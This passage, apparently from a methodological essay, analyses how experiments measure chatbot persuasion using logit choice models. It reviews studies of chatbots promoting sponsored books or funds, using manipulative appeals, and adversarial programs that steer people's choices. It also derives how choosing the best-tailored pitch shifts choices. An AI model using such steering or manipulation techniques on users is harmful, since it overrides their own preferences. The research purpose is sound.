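The dominance benchmark also does not measure how far people's choices are from their preferences. Without advice, 87.7% of investors chose B when it was better and only 28.1% chose A when A was better, so most chose B either way, perhaps because they looked mainly at the percentage fee. When the neutrally presented chatbot promoted A, the share choosing A rose to 74.4% where A was better and to 51.6% where it was worse. The chatbot therefore improved many people's choices and worsened many others', but in both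 cases it moved people away from the fund that most would have chosen without advice.

Because 28.1% is less than half, the payoffs also can't serve as the utilities in a simple logit model. To find out what these investors thought of the funds before the advice, an analyst would have to ask them.

### Human persuaders

Comparing an AI with a human persuader shows whether the AI's influence goes beyond what a salesperson could achieve. The comparison is also necessary for testing the assumption that noise does not depend on the persuader, because that assumption covers people as well as machines.

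The human advisers in Greubel and colleagues' experiment earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Lay advisers influenced investors significantly less than the bank's chatbot did, whichever fund they promoted. Professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbot. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbot groups combined, but the difference was not significant. Only 200 investors met a professional, too few to settle whether the chatbot was more persuasive.

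An AI and a person also differ in how much they write and how quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far each could move people's attitudes to British policies. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. The AI moved attitudes 4.1 points further than debaters whom the researchers had coached, but this advantage disappeared when they slowed the AI down and kept its messages to about the debaters' length. If people chose less consistently after talking to an AI than to a person, the length and speed of the AI's messages could be the reason. Testing a version of the AI that matches the person's message length and speed would help to check this.

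Participants' beliefs about their partner can also confound the comparison. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) truthfully told participants whether they would talk to a person or an AI. Everyone who talked to the AI believed they had talked to an AI, but only 64% of those advised by a person believed they had talked to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues did not announce the partner's identity.

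### Choices with consequences

Participants in Werner and colleagues' study never had to buy the novel they chose, so they lost nothing by giving in to the chatbot. Real stakes make a choice more likely to reflect what someone wants, but only if the stakes depend on the choice the persuader is trying to influence.

Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment picked a book they expected to receive, then could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the group, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had just gone along with the chatbot should have taken the dollar more often.

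That conclusion is too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred the dollar, which suggests that most didn't care much about the book they had chosen. The test also compares the book with a dollar rather than with the book the person would otherwise have picked. If the chatbot moved a reader from a book she valued at $3 to one she valued at $2, she would keep either book over the dollar.

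After a debriefing that identified the sponsored books, participants decided again whether to keep their book. The share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. It fell by 3.2 points in the placement group and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. The placement chatbot had not argued for the sponsored books, so some people were probably reacting to the news that a chatbot had favoured a sponsor. The 5-point drop therefore doesn't measure how many people regretted being persuaded.

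Akbulut and colleagues also let participants donate part of a bonus to a political cause, stake it on their chosen investments, or give it up for a trial of a supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the causes and products were fictitious. Compared with the one-sided cards, talking to the chatbot significantly changed these decisions only in the investment task. In that task, people staked money on whatever portfolio they had just chosen, so their willingness to stake it may show confidence in that portfolio more than a move towards the fund that the chatbot promoted.

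### Donations with and without an instruction to persuade

Two experiments on charitable giving reached very different results. In one by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser from a British fundraising firm, or an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable.

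Maier and colleagues found no significant effect. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. On average they donated £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another participant, and £30.40 without advice. A rough 95% interval for the AI's effect, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from £10 less to £1 more. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, but an increase of 21% of the prize, about £20, would be far outside this interval.

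An obvious explanation is that Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to raise donations, using facts about what a donation achieves, while Maier and colleagues only described the decision to GPT-5.5 and asked it to stay on topic. Without an instruction to raise donations, GPT-5.5 affirmed what people were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to people, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

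The results for human persuaders fit this explanation, since the canvassers had a goal and raised donations, while Maier and colleagues' human advisers had no goal and didn't raise donations. The results for sponsored books also fit, because the instruction to persuade made a large difference with the same models and catalogue. But the donation experiments also differed in the amount of money, the chance of receiving it, the charity and the comparison group. Only Maier and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI. Testing both versions of the instructions in the same donation task would show how much the instruction matters.

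However, an AI can change choices without trying to persuade anyone. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two fixed recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their portfolio. One was a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and the other a cautious one from GPT-4o, both leading models when the experiment took place in spring 2024. There was no conversation, and adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

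Choi and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation is 0 and the risky one is 1. The groups given the two recommendations ended 0.37 apart on average, so their choices differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Of the 81% of people who revised their portfolio, almost all moved towards the recommendation, by about half the distance. The study had no group that revised without a recommendation, so the 81% may include people who would have changed something anyway. Second thoughts should affect both groups equally, so the 0.37 difference doesn't have this problem.

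An AI's instructions to persuade may therefore matter less than whether its recommendation differs from what people would have chosen. In the malaria experiment, GPT-5.5 suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, on average about £6 above what people gave without advice. If participants had moved 37% of the way toward the suggested amount, as with the pensions, donations would have risen by about £1.50, too little for that experiment to detect. An instruction to promote one option makes the AI recommend it whatever the person wants, and may also lead it to keep arguing.

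Telling an AI to manipulate people may add little to its influence if it already has an option to promote. Akbulut and colleagues gave both versions of their chatbot a hidden goal, but told only one to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy task, 30.3% of the manipulative version's messages contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the other's, yet the two were about equally persuasive. The manipulative version did better on one of four measures in the investment task and on both measures of changed preferences in the supplement task. Giving the AI a list of psychological tactics had similarly mixed effects in Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

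### Several choices at different utility gaps

One choice per person leaves open whether the persuader added value to the promoted option or made people choose less carefully. In the earlier health-plan example, a shift of 2 log-odds towards plan B and a fall in β from 3 to 1 explained the same choices equally well. The two explanations make different predictions when the utility gap between the plans is smaller or larger:

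| Utility advantage of plan A | Choose A without the chatbot | Choose A after a shift of 2 towards B | Choose A after β falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 98% | 88% |

If people are indifferent between the plans, a persuader that only confuses them has no effect, while one that shifts utility towards B has a large effect. If they strongly prefer A, confusion has a larger effect. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two by offering each person several pairs of plans, some close in value and others not. This also shows how consistent each person is.

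The drawback is that people may become tired or suspicious after the first sales pitch. To help measure such changes, the researcher can randomise the order of the pairs and include some for which the chatbot promotes nothing.

The gap between the funds varies somewhat in Greubel and colleagues' data, growing as the amount invested moves away from 66.7. Investors were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund for each unit they were from that point. But each investor chose only once and had picked the amount themselves, so investors with larger gaps may have differed in other ways, such as how well they understood the task. Hackenburg and colleagues had many people hold several conversations about different policies, but recorded their attitudes as ratings instead of choices.

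None of the experiments in the table collected several choices per person at known utility gaps under the same kind of persuasion.

| Experiment | Individual preferences recorded beforehand | Promotion reversed | Repeated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues, novels | No | Yes | No |
| Salvi and colleagues, eBooks | No | Random fifth of the books promoted | Only keeping the book or taking $1, before and after debriefing |
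| Greubel and colleagues, funds | No, one fund is objectively better | Yes | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Yes, willingness to donate | No, always towards donating | A second donation decision months later |
| Maier and colleagues, donations | Yes, but only in the groups with advice | No promoted option | Amount stated before and after advice |
| Choi and colleagues, pensions | Yes, a full portfolio | Yes, one of two recommendations at random | Portfolio before and after the recommendation |
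| Akbulut and colleagues, three topics | Yes, on a scale of 0–100 | Yes, the AI argued for either side | Ratings before and after, then separate decisions about action and money |

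## Where persuasion enters the choice model

Offering people several pairs of plans helps only if the analyst has decided what persuasion could have changed. Without a persuader, the log-odds of choosing plan B over plan A are β(u_B − u_A). A chatbot that promotes B may make B more attractive in itself, change what the woman cares about or believes, or make her choose less carefully. It may also stop her from considering plan A, or she may simply follow its recommendation. Each of these effects alters a different part of the model, and most leave a recognisable pattern in people's choices.

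### A utility shift or a change in β

The simplest way to add persuasion is to give the promoted option a fixed bonus:

log-odds of B over A = β(u_B − u_A) + δ.

The utility shift δ is measured in log-odds here and equals δ/β units of utility. It is the same for every pair of plans, so B gains whether it was ahead or behind. A third plan C would lose share along with A, and the odds between A and C would not change.

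If the chatbot changes the noise parameter instead, the formula becomes

log-odds of B over A = β′(u_B − u_A),

where β′ is the new value. A lower β′ moves every pair towards an even split. This helps B only where A was ahead. Where people already preferred B, confusing them makes fewer of them choose it.

Suppose plan A has a stated advantage of 1 and β = 1, so 73% choose A. When a chatbot promotes B, the share choosing A falls to 50%. A shift of δ = 1 towards B could explain this, because it cancels A's advantage. Random choice (β′ = 0) could explain it equally well, and so could any combination in which δ equals β′.

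A second pair, in which A's advantage is 3, distinguishes the two explanations. Without the chatbot, 95% choose A. If the chatbot shifts utility by 1, 88% still choose A, but if people are choosing at random, only 50% do.

Two pairs are also enough to solve for both parameters. Let L₁ and L₃ be the log-odds of choosing A after the persuasion when its advantage is 1 and 3. Then

β′ = (L₃ − L₁)/2 and δ = β′ − L₁.

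With shares of 50% and 88%, L₁ is 0 and L₃ is 2, so β′ and δ are both 1. The solution is right only if the chatbot added the same δ to B in both pairs and changed nothing else.

### Changed weights on attributes

A chatbot that talks at length about premiums may lead the woman to care more about them. If her utilities are weighted sums of attributes, and the chatbot adds Δ_k to her weight on attribute k, the log-odds of B over A become

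β Σ (w_k + Δ_k)(x_Bk − x_Ak).

Changing her weights by Δ_k shifts the log-odds of choosing B over A by β Σ Δ_k(x_Bk − x_Ak), which depends on how the plans differ. Suppose β = 1, B scores one unit better than A on price, and the chatbot adds 1 to the weight on price. B's log-odds then rise by 1, as in the worked example. They would not change if the plans cost the same, and would rise by 2 if B were two units better on price. A cheap plan that the chatbot never mentioned also gains. An experimenter can therefore check for changed weights by including unpromoted plans that share the promoted plan's selling point.

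Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, fitted a model of this type to people who had an AI's help in judging whether patients had diabetes. Each patient had six features, such as age and blood glucose, scaled from 0 to 1. Without help, the log-odds of answering "diabetes" were w·x, the weighted sum of the features. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence c from the start, the log-odds became

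(w + s c d)·x,

where s is +1 if the AI's answer was "diabetes" and −1 otherwise, and d lists how much the person changes each weight. Li and colleagues required all the changes in d to have the same sign for a given person. Because the features are never negative, the new weights then move someone who trusts the AI towards its answer, and someone who distrusts it away. For any one patient, this has the same effect as a utility shift of s c (d·x).

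In the experiment, 202 participants each judged 30 patients. One group worked alone, and Li and colleagues used its answers to estimate how people weigh the features without help. They then fitted d to half of each remaining person's answers and predicted the other half. For people who saw the AI's answer from the start, the predictions were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for an ordinary logistic regression that treated the AI's answer and confidence as two more features.

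This comparison can't show whether the AI changed people's weights or just added a bonus to its own answer. The regression is close to a model with a plain utility shift, but it had to estimate everything about each person from 15 answers, while the nudge model began with the weights of the group that worked alone. Li and colleagues credit these starting weights for their model's advantage when data are scarce.

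The fitted changes were larger for people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking than for people who answered it intuitively. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people noticed how good the AI was, since it was right 87% of the time. But reflective people may also have been better at recognising diabetes, in which case they would have agreed with a good AI more often anyway. The model would count this extra agreement as the AI's influence, because it estimates unaided judgement only from the group that worked alone and assumes that people who saw the AI's answer from the start would otherwise have answered like the average member of that group.

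For people who first gave their own answer, Li and colleagues fitted separate changes for cases where the AI agreed and cases where it disagreed. Reflective people moved further towards the AI when it agreed with them than when it disagreed. An AI that promotes an option against someone's stated preference disagrees with that person, so a model fitted mostly to cases of agreement could overstate its influence.

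### Changed beliefs about outcomes

The woman may care about the same things as before but expect something different from the plans. If she is unsure which of several states of the world s is true, the utility of plan j is an average over them:

u_j = Σ π(s) v_j(s),

where π(s) is the probability she gives to state s and v_j(s) is what plan j is worth to her in that state. A persuader that changes her probabilities to π′(s) adds

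β Σ [π′(s) − π(s)] [v_B(s) − v_A(s)]

to the log-odds of B over A. Suppose she is 90% sure that her doctor accepts plan A, and that keeping her doctor is worth 2 units of utility. If the chatbot lowers that probability to 40%, plan A loses 1 unit. With β = 1, this is the same shift of 1 log-odds as before, whether or not the chatbot told her the truth.

A change in belief affects every choice that depends on that belief and no others. Researchers can also detect it by asking about the belief directly. Because β multiplies the change, the same news shifts a consistent chooser's log-odds more than an inconsistent chooser's, whereas a δ fixed in log-odds shifts both equally.

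In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed during a conversation with GPT-5. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as that social media make people stupid, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the side they did not favour, and they rated the claim again after each of its messages. Some participants supplied a decision from their own lives, which the researchers turned into a claim such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role."

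The researchers used k-means to sort 84 of these records into two clusters. In one, 44 people barely moved. In the other, 40 people moved about eleven times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. K-means will divide even a smooth spread of changes into groups, so the clusters don't establish that some people are persuadable and others are not. Moore, Goodman and colleagues say that the clusters mainly reflect how far people moved overall. The drift back matters for measuring choices, since someone who has to choose straight after the second message may choose differently from someone who chooses at the end.

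Their model of a person being persuaded is a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs with probabilities that depend on one another. Beliefs about attention spans, for example, affect the belief about social media. A language model breaks each message into separate arguments and scores how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, from u = −1 to u = 1. An argument also has a force f, which depends on its relevance to a particular belief and on how the simulated person responds to logic, emotion and authority. If u is positive, the model multiplies the odds of the belief by

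1 + f u,

and if u is negative, it divides them by 1 + f|u|. An argument with f = 0.5 and u = 1 raises a belief from 50% to 60%, and a second one like it raises the belief to 69%. The changes then spread through the network.

A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving this simulation 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing the same part 65. But the simulation was only slightly better than the alternatives at predicting actual people. When Moore, Goodman and colleagues started it from real participants' beliefs, its average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary language model. They call this a pilot result.

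They did not record choices or fit a noise parameter. To predict choices from the traced beliefs, a researcher would also need to know how much the person values each outcome and to estimate β from decisions made after the conversation.

### Options dropped from consideration

People choosing from a long list rarely compare everything on it, and a persuader can influence which options they compare. If a person considers only the options in a set S, the logit formula applies within that set. Averaging over the sets that different people might consider gives

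P(B) = Σ Pr(S) exp(βu_B) / Σ exp(βu_j),

where the outer sum runs over the sets that contain B and the inner one over the options j in each set. Promotion changes the probabilities Pr(S) and leaves the utilities and β alone. The eBook chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment may have worked partly in this way, by giving readers little reason to look at books without a sponsor.

Researchers can distinguish getting people to dismiss an option from shifting utility by checking the share of an option that nobody promotes. Suppose there are three plans and β = 1, where A has a utility of 1 and B and C have a utility of 0. At first, 58% of people choose A, and B and C get 21% each. If the chatbot promotes B by getting half the people to dismiss A, the shares of B and C both rise to 36%. If it raises B's share to 36% by shifting utility towards B, C's share falls to 17%. With only two plans,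 researchers can't make this comparison because there is no third plan, and everyone who dismisses A chooses B.

### People who simply follow the advice

Some people may choose the promoted option because the chatbot recommended it, without comparing it with anything. If a share q of people do this and the rest choose as they would have done without the chatbot, then

P(B) = q + (1 − q)P₀(B),

where P₀(B) is the share who would have chosen B without the chatbot. In the worked example, q has to be 32% for the share choosing A to fall from 73% to 50%. With two plans, the formula is the same as for 32% of people dropping A from consideration. The table compares this explanation with a utility shift and with random choice.

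| Utility advantage of A | Choose A without the chatbot | After a shift of 1 towards B | If everyone chooses at random | If 32% follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 50% | 68% |

If 32% of people follow the advice, at most 68% choose A, however much better it is. An analyst who has only the two pairs with advantages of 1 and 3 would solve for β′ and δ from shares of 50% and 65% and get 0.31 for each. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that the chatbot made people much less consistent, even though 68% of them chose exactly as before. A third pair would reveal the mistake, because β′ = δ = 0.31 predicts that 78% will choose A when its advantage is 5, but the actual share would be 68%.

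Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated how often people follow an AI's recommendation without asking them for their own answer first. Sixty people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "knife" and "bear", sometimes with suggestions from an image classifier and sometimes without. Let θ be the probability that a person would get a picture right alone, and α the probability that they switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. When the AI is right, they choose the correct category with probability

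θ + (1 − θ)α,

which is the same formula with θ in place of P₀(B) and α in place of q. If θ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the person is right 80% of the time when the AI is right. When the AI suggests a wrong category, the person chooses that category 51% of the time, compared with about 3% without the suggestion.

Estimating α requires knowing what people would have answered alone. Tejeda and colleagues inferred this from each person's results on pictures they judged without AI help and from other people's results on the same pictures. They let α depend on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three classifiers the person used. People were most likely to follow the AI when they were unsure and it was confident, and they followed more accurate classifiers more often. A second experiment found a similar, though not identical, pattern when 75 people answered before seeing the AI's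 suggestion, which let the researchers count directly how often people switched answers.

The same approach could help persuasion researchers avoid the consistency effect, because nobody would have to say beforehand which option they prefer. It works well for pictures because everyone is trying to give the same correct answer, so one person's mistakes are evidence of how hard a picture is for others. But people have different preferences about health plans, so a researcher would have to infer each person's choice from their other choices or from the weights they give to attributes.

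The dependence on confidence also makes it harder to recognise advice-following from choices. If people follow the advice less often when they have a clear preference, q falls as the utility gap grows. Suppose 32% follow it when A's advantage is 1, 8% when it is 3 and 1% when it is 5. These rates produce almost exactly the same choice shares as a utility shift of 1. Distinguishing the two explanations then requires evidence other than choices, such as how long people took to decide or whether they can say anything about the plan they rejected.

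### How a persuader can turn noise into a shift

A persuader can make people choose B more often without making B more attractive on average. Suppose a chatbot has N possible pitches for plan B, one about dental cover, another about the phone app, and so on. Pitch i gives B a utility of u_B + ε_i. The errors ε_i are independent and follow the same extreme-value distribution as the error on plan A. If the chatbot picks a pitch at random, the ordinary logit formula applies. If it knows which pitch will work best on this particular woman and uses that one, B gets the largest of the N errors. The probability that the largest is no more than x is

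[exp(−exp(−βx))]^N = exp(−N exp(−βx)) = exp(−exp(−β(x − (ln N)/β))).

This is the original distribution moved up by (ln N)/β, with the same β. Therefore

log-odds of B over A = β(u_B − u_A) + ln N.

If the plans are equally good and N = 5, five people in six (83%) choose B. In the worked example, three pitches cut the share choosing A from 73% to 48%. Each additional pitch has a smaller effect than the last, since each doubling of N adds the same 0.69 to the log-odds.

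This idealised derivation relies on demanding assumptions. The chatbot has to predict perfectly which pitch will work best, and the pitches must not affect how the woman feels about plan A. If it finds the best of five pitches only half the time and otherwise picks at random, B's share falls from 83% to 67%, the same as with perfect knowledge of two pitches. The errors also have to be independent across pitches. If a woman who dislikes one pitch dislikes them all, five pitches are no better than one.

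The extreme-value distribution also matters because it keeps β the same. With normally distributed errors, the best of five pitches varies about a third less from person to person than a single pitch, so the chatbot would reduce the noise as well as add a shift.

A chatbot can predict the errors at least in part, because they contain everything the analyst failed to measure and it can find out some of that by asking. If the woman mentions that she travels a lot, the chatbot can choose the pitch about cover abroad. The derivation also implies that pitches can move people with a low β further from the option they prefer. When A has an advantage of 1, five pitches raise B's share from 27% to 65% if β = 1, but only from 5% to 20% if β = 3.

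### Steering people with a model of their choices

Experiments with much simpler choices show that a program can steer people by predicting what they will do next. In Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face told them whether they had won a reward. An adversary, a program trained to make them favour one square, decided before each choice which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it could not simply reward one square more often.

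Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. The network's final step is the logit formula, which turns its summary of a person's history into a probability for each square. They then trained the adversary by having it play against the network many times, and tested it on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time. That is a shift of about 0.85 log-odds from an even split, calculated from the average share rather than estimated with a fitted model.

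The adversary tended to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. People therefore saw the target's rewards and missed many of the others, which affected their beliefs about the squares. The adversary did better still against the neural network, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those whose choices trained the network, which could explain the gap. An adversary may also learn to exploit errors in the model that real people don't share, so tests on simulated people can overestimate a persuader's power.

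The task came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which contrasts steering people by rules of thumb with steering them by a quantitative model. In simulations, the target option was chosen 64% of the time under a reward schedule designed with the correct model of the chooser, 55% under an intuitive schedule, and 53% under a schedule designed with the wrong model. A persuader that uses a poor model of its audience to optimise its approach may therefore do worse than one that relies on intuition.

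Dan and Loewenstein then invited other researchers to compete at biasing people's choices in this task. They and Ori Plonsky report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that a model-based approach was the most successful. According to a press summary from Technion UK (2025), the winning model was CATIE, which had been the wrong model in the earlier simulations.

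Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), who also competed, give a different account in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They report that their algorithm beat every other entry among the 3,521 participants, with 69.8% of choices going to the target. They based it on the idea that people like regular patterns, not on a quantitative model of choice. It rewarded choices of the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke the pattern whenever someone tried the other option. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the competition, because some entries fixed their rewards in advance while this algorithm reacted to each choice.

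Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, which would be a utility shift. But their participants also found fewer rewards per choice on the non-target side, because the algorithm had hidden them where people were unlikely to look. Someone who cared only about rewards would therefore have come to believe that the target gave more of them. Choosing the target so often reduced the number of rewards participants won. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 on average, and the rest won 24.6.

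## Estimating the shift and the noise

Suppose a researcher has recorded how much more each person values plan A than plan B, randomly assigned some of them to talk to a chatbot that promotes B, and noted what everyone chose. The researcher then estimates the shift and the noise parameter by finding the values that make those choices most probable. Different combinations of the two can fit almost equally well, so the researcher also has to report how uncertain each estimate is.

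### The likelihood

For each choice, let x be A's stated advantage over B. Let T be 1 if the chatbot promoted B to that person and 0 if the person was in the control group. A model in which the chatbot can change both the value of B and the noise is

log-odds of A over B = a + (β + γT)x − δT.

Here β is the noise parameter in the control group, γ is the chatbot's effect on it, and δ is the shift towards B in log-odds. The constant a allows for a general liking for A that the stated preferences didn't capture, and is 0 if they captured everything.

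For any values of these four parameters, the formula gives a probability P that the person chooses A. The likelihood is the probability of the whole set of choices, found by multiplying P for every choice of A and 1 − P for every choice of B. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

ln L = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make this sum as large as possible. Any statistics package can do it, because the model is a logistic regression with x, T and their product as predictors.

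The researcher should fit the control and persuasion groups together, because δ and γ are both differences between the groups and a joint fit gives their standard errors directly. If the experiment uses reversed promotion, δr replaces −δT, where r is 1 when the chatbot promotes A, −1 when it promotes B and 0 in the control group.

### Fixing the units of utility

β and utility enter the formula only as a product, so choice data alone cannot identify them separately. Researchers who train language models on people's choices between answers have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they cannot identify β without a "calibration reward function", which supplies utilities from outside the choices. They also usually set β to 1, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that using a single fixed β treats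 shared biases as random error.

When stated preferences are measured in rating points, β is the change in log-odds per point of stated advantage. When the experimenter sets the payoffs, β is the change per dollar. Errors in the recorded preferences lower the fitted β, so its value depends on the survey as well as the people.

Without independent estimates of the utilities, the researcher can set β to 1 in the control group and estimate the utilities from that group's choices. The researcher can then estimate the persuasion group's β relative to the control group's. A value of 0.74 means that choices respond 26% less to the same differences in utility. This works only if both groups would value the plans alike apart from the shift. A chatbot that made people care 26% less about every attribute would produce the same choices as one that lowered their β by 26%.

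### An example with four groups of choices

Suppose the researcher observes 400 independent choices in each of four cells. Plan A has a stated advantage of 1 in two cells and 3 in the other two. The control shares are the logit formula's predictions for β = 1, so they do not correspond to whole numbers of people.

| Stated advantage of A | Group | Choose A | Log-odds of A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
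| 1 | Control | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Control | 95.3% | 3.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | B promoted | 38% | −0.49 | 0.10 |
| 3 | B promoted | 73% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The standard error of each log-odds is 1/√(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of choices. It is largest in the second row because only about 19 of the 400 people chose B.

In the control group, two extra points of advantage raise the log-odds by 2, so β is 1. When the chatbot promotes B, the same two points raise the log-odds by 1.48, so β is 0.74. To find the shift, the researcher extends each group's line back to an advantage of 0. There, the log-odds are 0 on the control line and −1.23 on the other, so the chatbot has lowered the intercept by 1.23, which is the value of δ.

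| Estimate | Value | Standard error | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards B (δ) | 1.23 | 0.26 | 0.72 to 1.75 | 4.7 |
| Change in the noise parameter (γ) | −0.26 | 0.15 | −0.55 to 0.04 | −1.7 |

The last column gives z, which is each estimate divided by its standard error. By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant if its z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The shift is clearly different from zero, but the change in noise is not. β may still have changed, since the interval runs from a slight rise to a fall of more than half.

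The two estimates also depend on each other, with a correlation of 0.87. No one in the example chose between equally good plans, so δ comes from extending a line beyond the data, and an error in the slope causes an error in δ. An overestimate of the fall in β will therefore usually come with an underestimate of δ.

Better-placed pairs would improve the estimates more than a modest increase in sample size. If A's advantage were −1 in half the choices and 1 in the others, the same 1,600 choices would give a standard error of 0.12 for both estimates. Estimating the shift would no longer require extending the line, and few cells would have shares close to 0% or 100%.

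These figures assume that the choices are independent. If each cell's 400 choices instead came from 40 people making ten each, and any two choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be 38% larger. The z statistic would fall to 3.4 for the shift and 1.2 for the noise.

### Converting the shift into units of utility

A shift of 1.23 log-odds is hard to compare with the ratings people gave. Dividing it by β converts it into rating points, but the result depends on which group's β the researcher uses. The shift is 1.23 points with the control group's β of 1 and 1.66 points with the persuasion group's β of 0.74.

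The larger figure, 1.66 points, is how far above plan B people would have to rate plan A for those who heard the sales pitch to split evenly between the two, because 0.74 × 1.66 = 1.23. The smaller figure is the number of rating points that would shift the log-odds by the same amount among people who choose as consistently as the control group.

The even-split point lies between the two advantages tested in the experiment, so the data determine it fairly well, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 1.87. Allowing for uncertainty about where the control group would split evenly widens the interval, which then runs from 1.2 to 2.1.

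A chatbot that shifts choices by 1.2 log-odds offsets a preference gap of 2.4 rating points if its users have a β of 0.5, but only 0.6 points if they have a β of 2. Ranking persuaders by log-odds can therefore give a different order from ranking them by rating points when their audiences differ in β.

### One choice per person

The calculation so far treats everyone in a cell as interchangeable. But when each person chooses only once, noise within people and differences in taste between them give the same likelihood, as McFadden's equivalence implies, so recruiting more people will not separate the two. Asking each person to choose twice will separate them, because 39% of people should change their answer the second time if everyone has β = 1, and no one should if people differ only in taste.

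With several choices per person, the researcher can give each person i their own taste and noise:

log-odds of A over B = a_i + (β_i + γT)x − δT.

Economists call this a mixed logit. They usually assume that the a_i follow a normal distribution and the β_i a distribution that allows only positive values. They then estimate the average and spread of each, along with γ and δ. If each person makes some choices with the chatbot and some without, the shift can vary between people too.

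*Discrete choice experiments* (Reynolds, Popova et al., 2025) explains how to collect repeated choices without exhausting participants. If a message has seven features with two versions each, there are 128 possible messages. A carefully selected fraction of them is usually enough to estimate each feature's separate effect, though not every interaction between features. A persuasion researcher could vary features of the plans and of the chatbot's pitch in the same way.

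### What happens when people with different β are pooled

An analyst who fits one β to everybody does not recover the average β. Suppose half the control group has β = 0.5 and half has β = 2, so the average is 1.25. At an advantage of 1, 75.2% of the group choose A, and at an advantage of 3, 90.8% do. The more consistent half already choose A most of the time at the smaller advantage, so the increase changes their choices less than the other half's. In log-odds, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of 0.52. The intercept looks like an unexplained preference for A, although nobody in the group has one.

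Pooling can also produce an apparent change in noise. Suppose the chatbot shifts everyone by 2 log-odds towards B without changing anyone's β. The pooled slope then rises from 0.59 to 0.71, and the estimated shift is 1.88. The analyst would wrongly conclude that people chose more consistently after talking to the chatbot.

Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, estimated the noise in people's choices while a machine talked to them. Forty people played 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each round, they picked one of eight gates, each with a reward, a penalty and a stated probability of a guard behind it. These numbers fixed the expected utility of every gate:

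utility = reward × (1 − probability of a guard) − penalty × probability of a guard.

The robot made scripted remarks, either encouraging or discouraging, that did not depend on how well the person was playing. It did not recommend a gate, so the experiment measured noise without a shift. Roth and colleagues pooled all the rounds in each group and estimated β by maximum likelihood. The estimate was 0.58 with encouragement and 0.51 with discouragement, and they concluded that discouraging language made people play less rationally.

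The data support that conclusion only weakly. Roth and colleagues gave no intervals for β, and each group had only 20 people. Some participants played a second session, in which the robot switched to the other kind of remark. Pooled β rose from 0.23 to 0.30 in those who heard encouragement first, and from 0.39 to 0.49 in those who heard discouragement first. Both groups improved by similar proportions, probably through practice, and the gap between the groups was larger than either improvement. Among people who played both sessions, individual differences seem to have mattered more than what the robot said.

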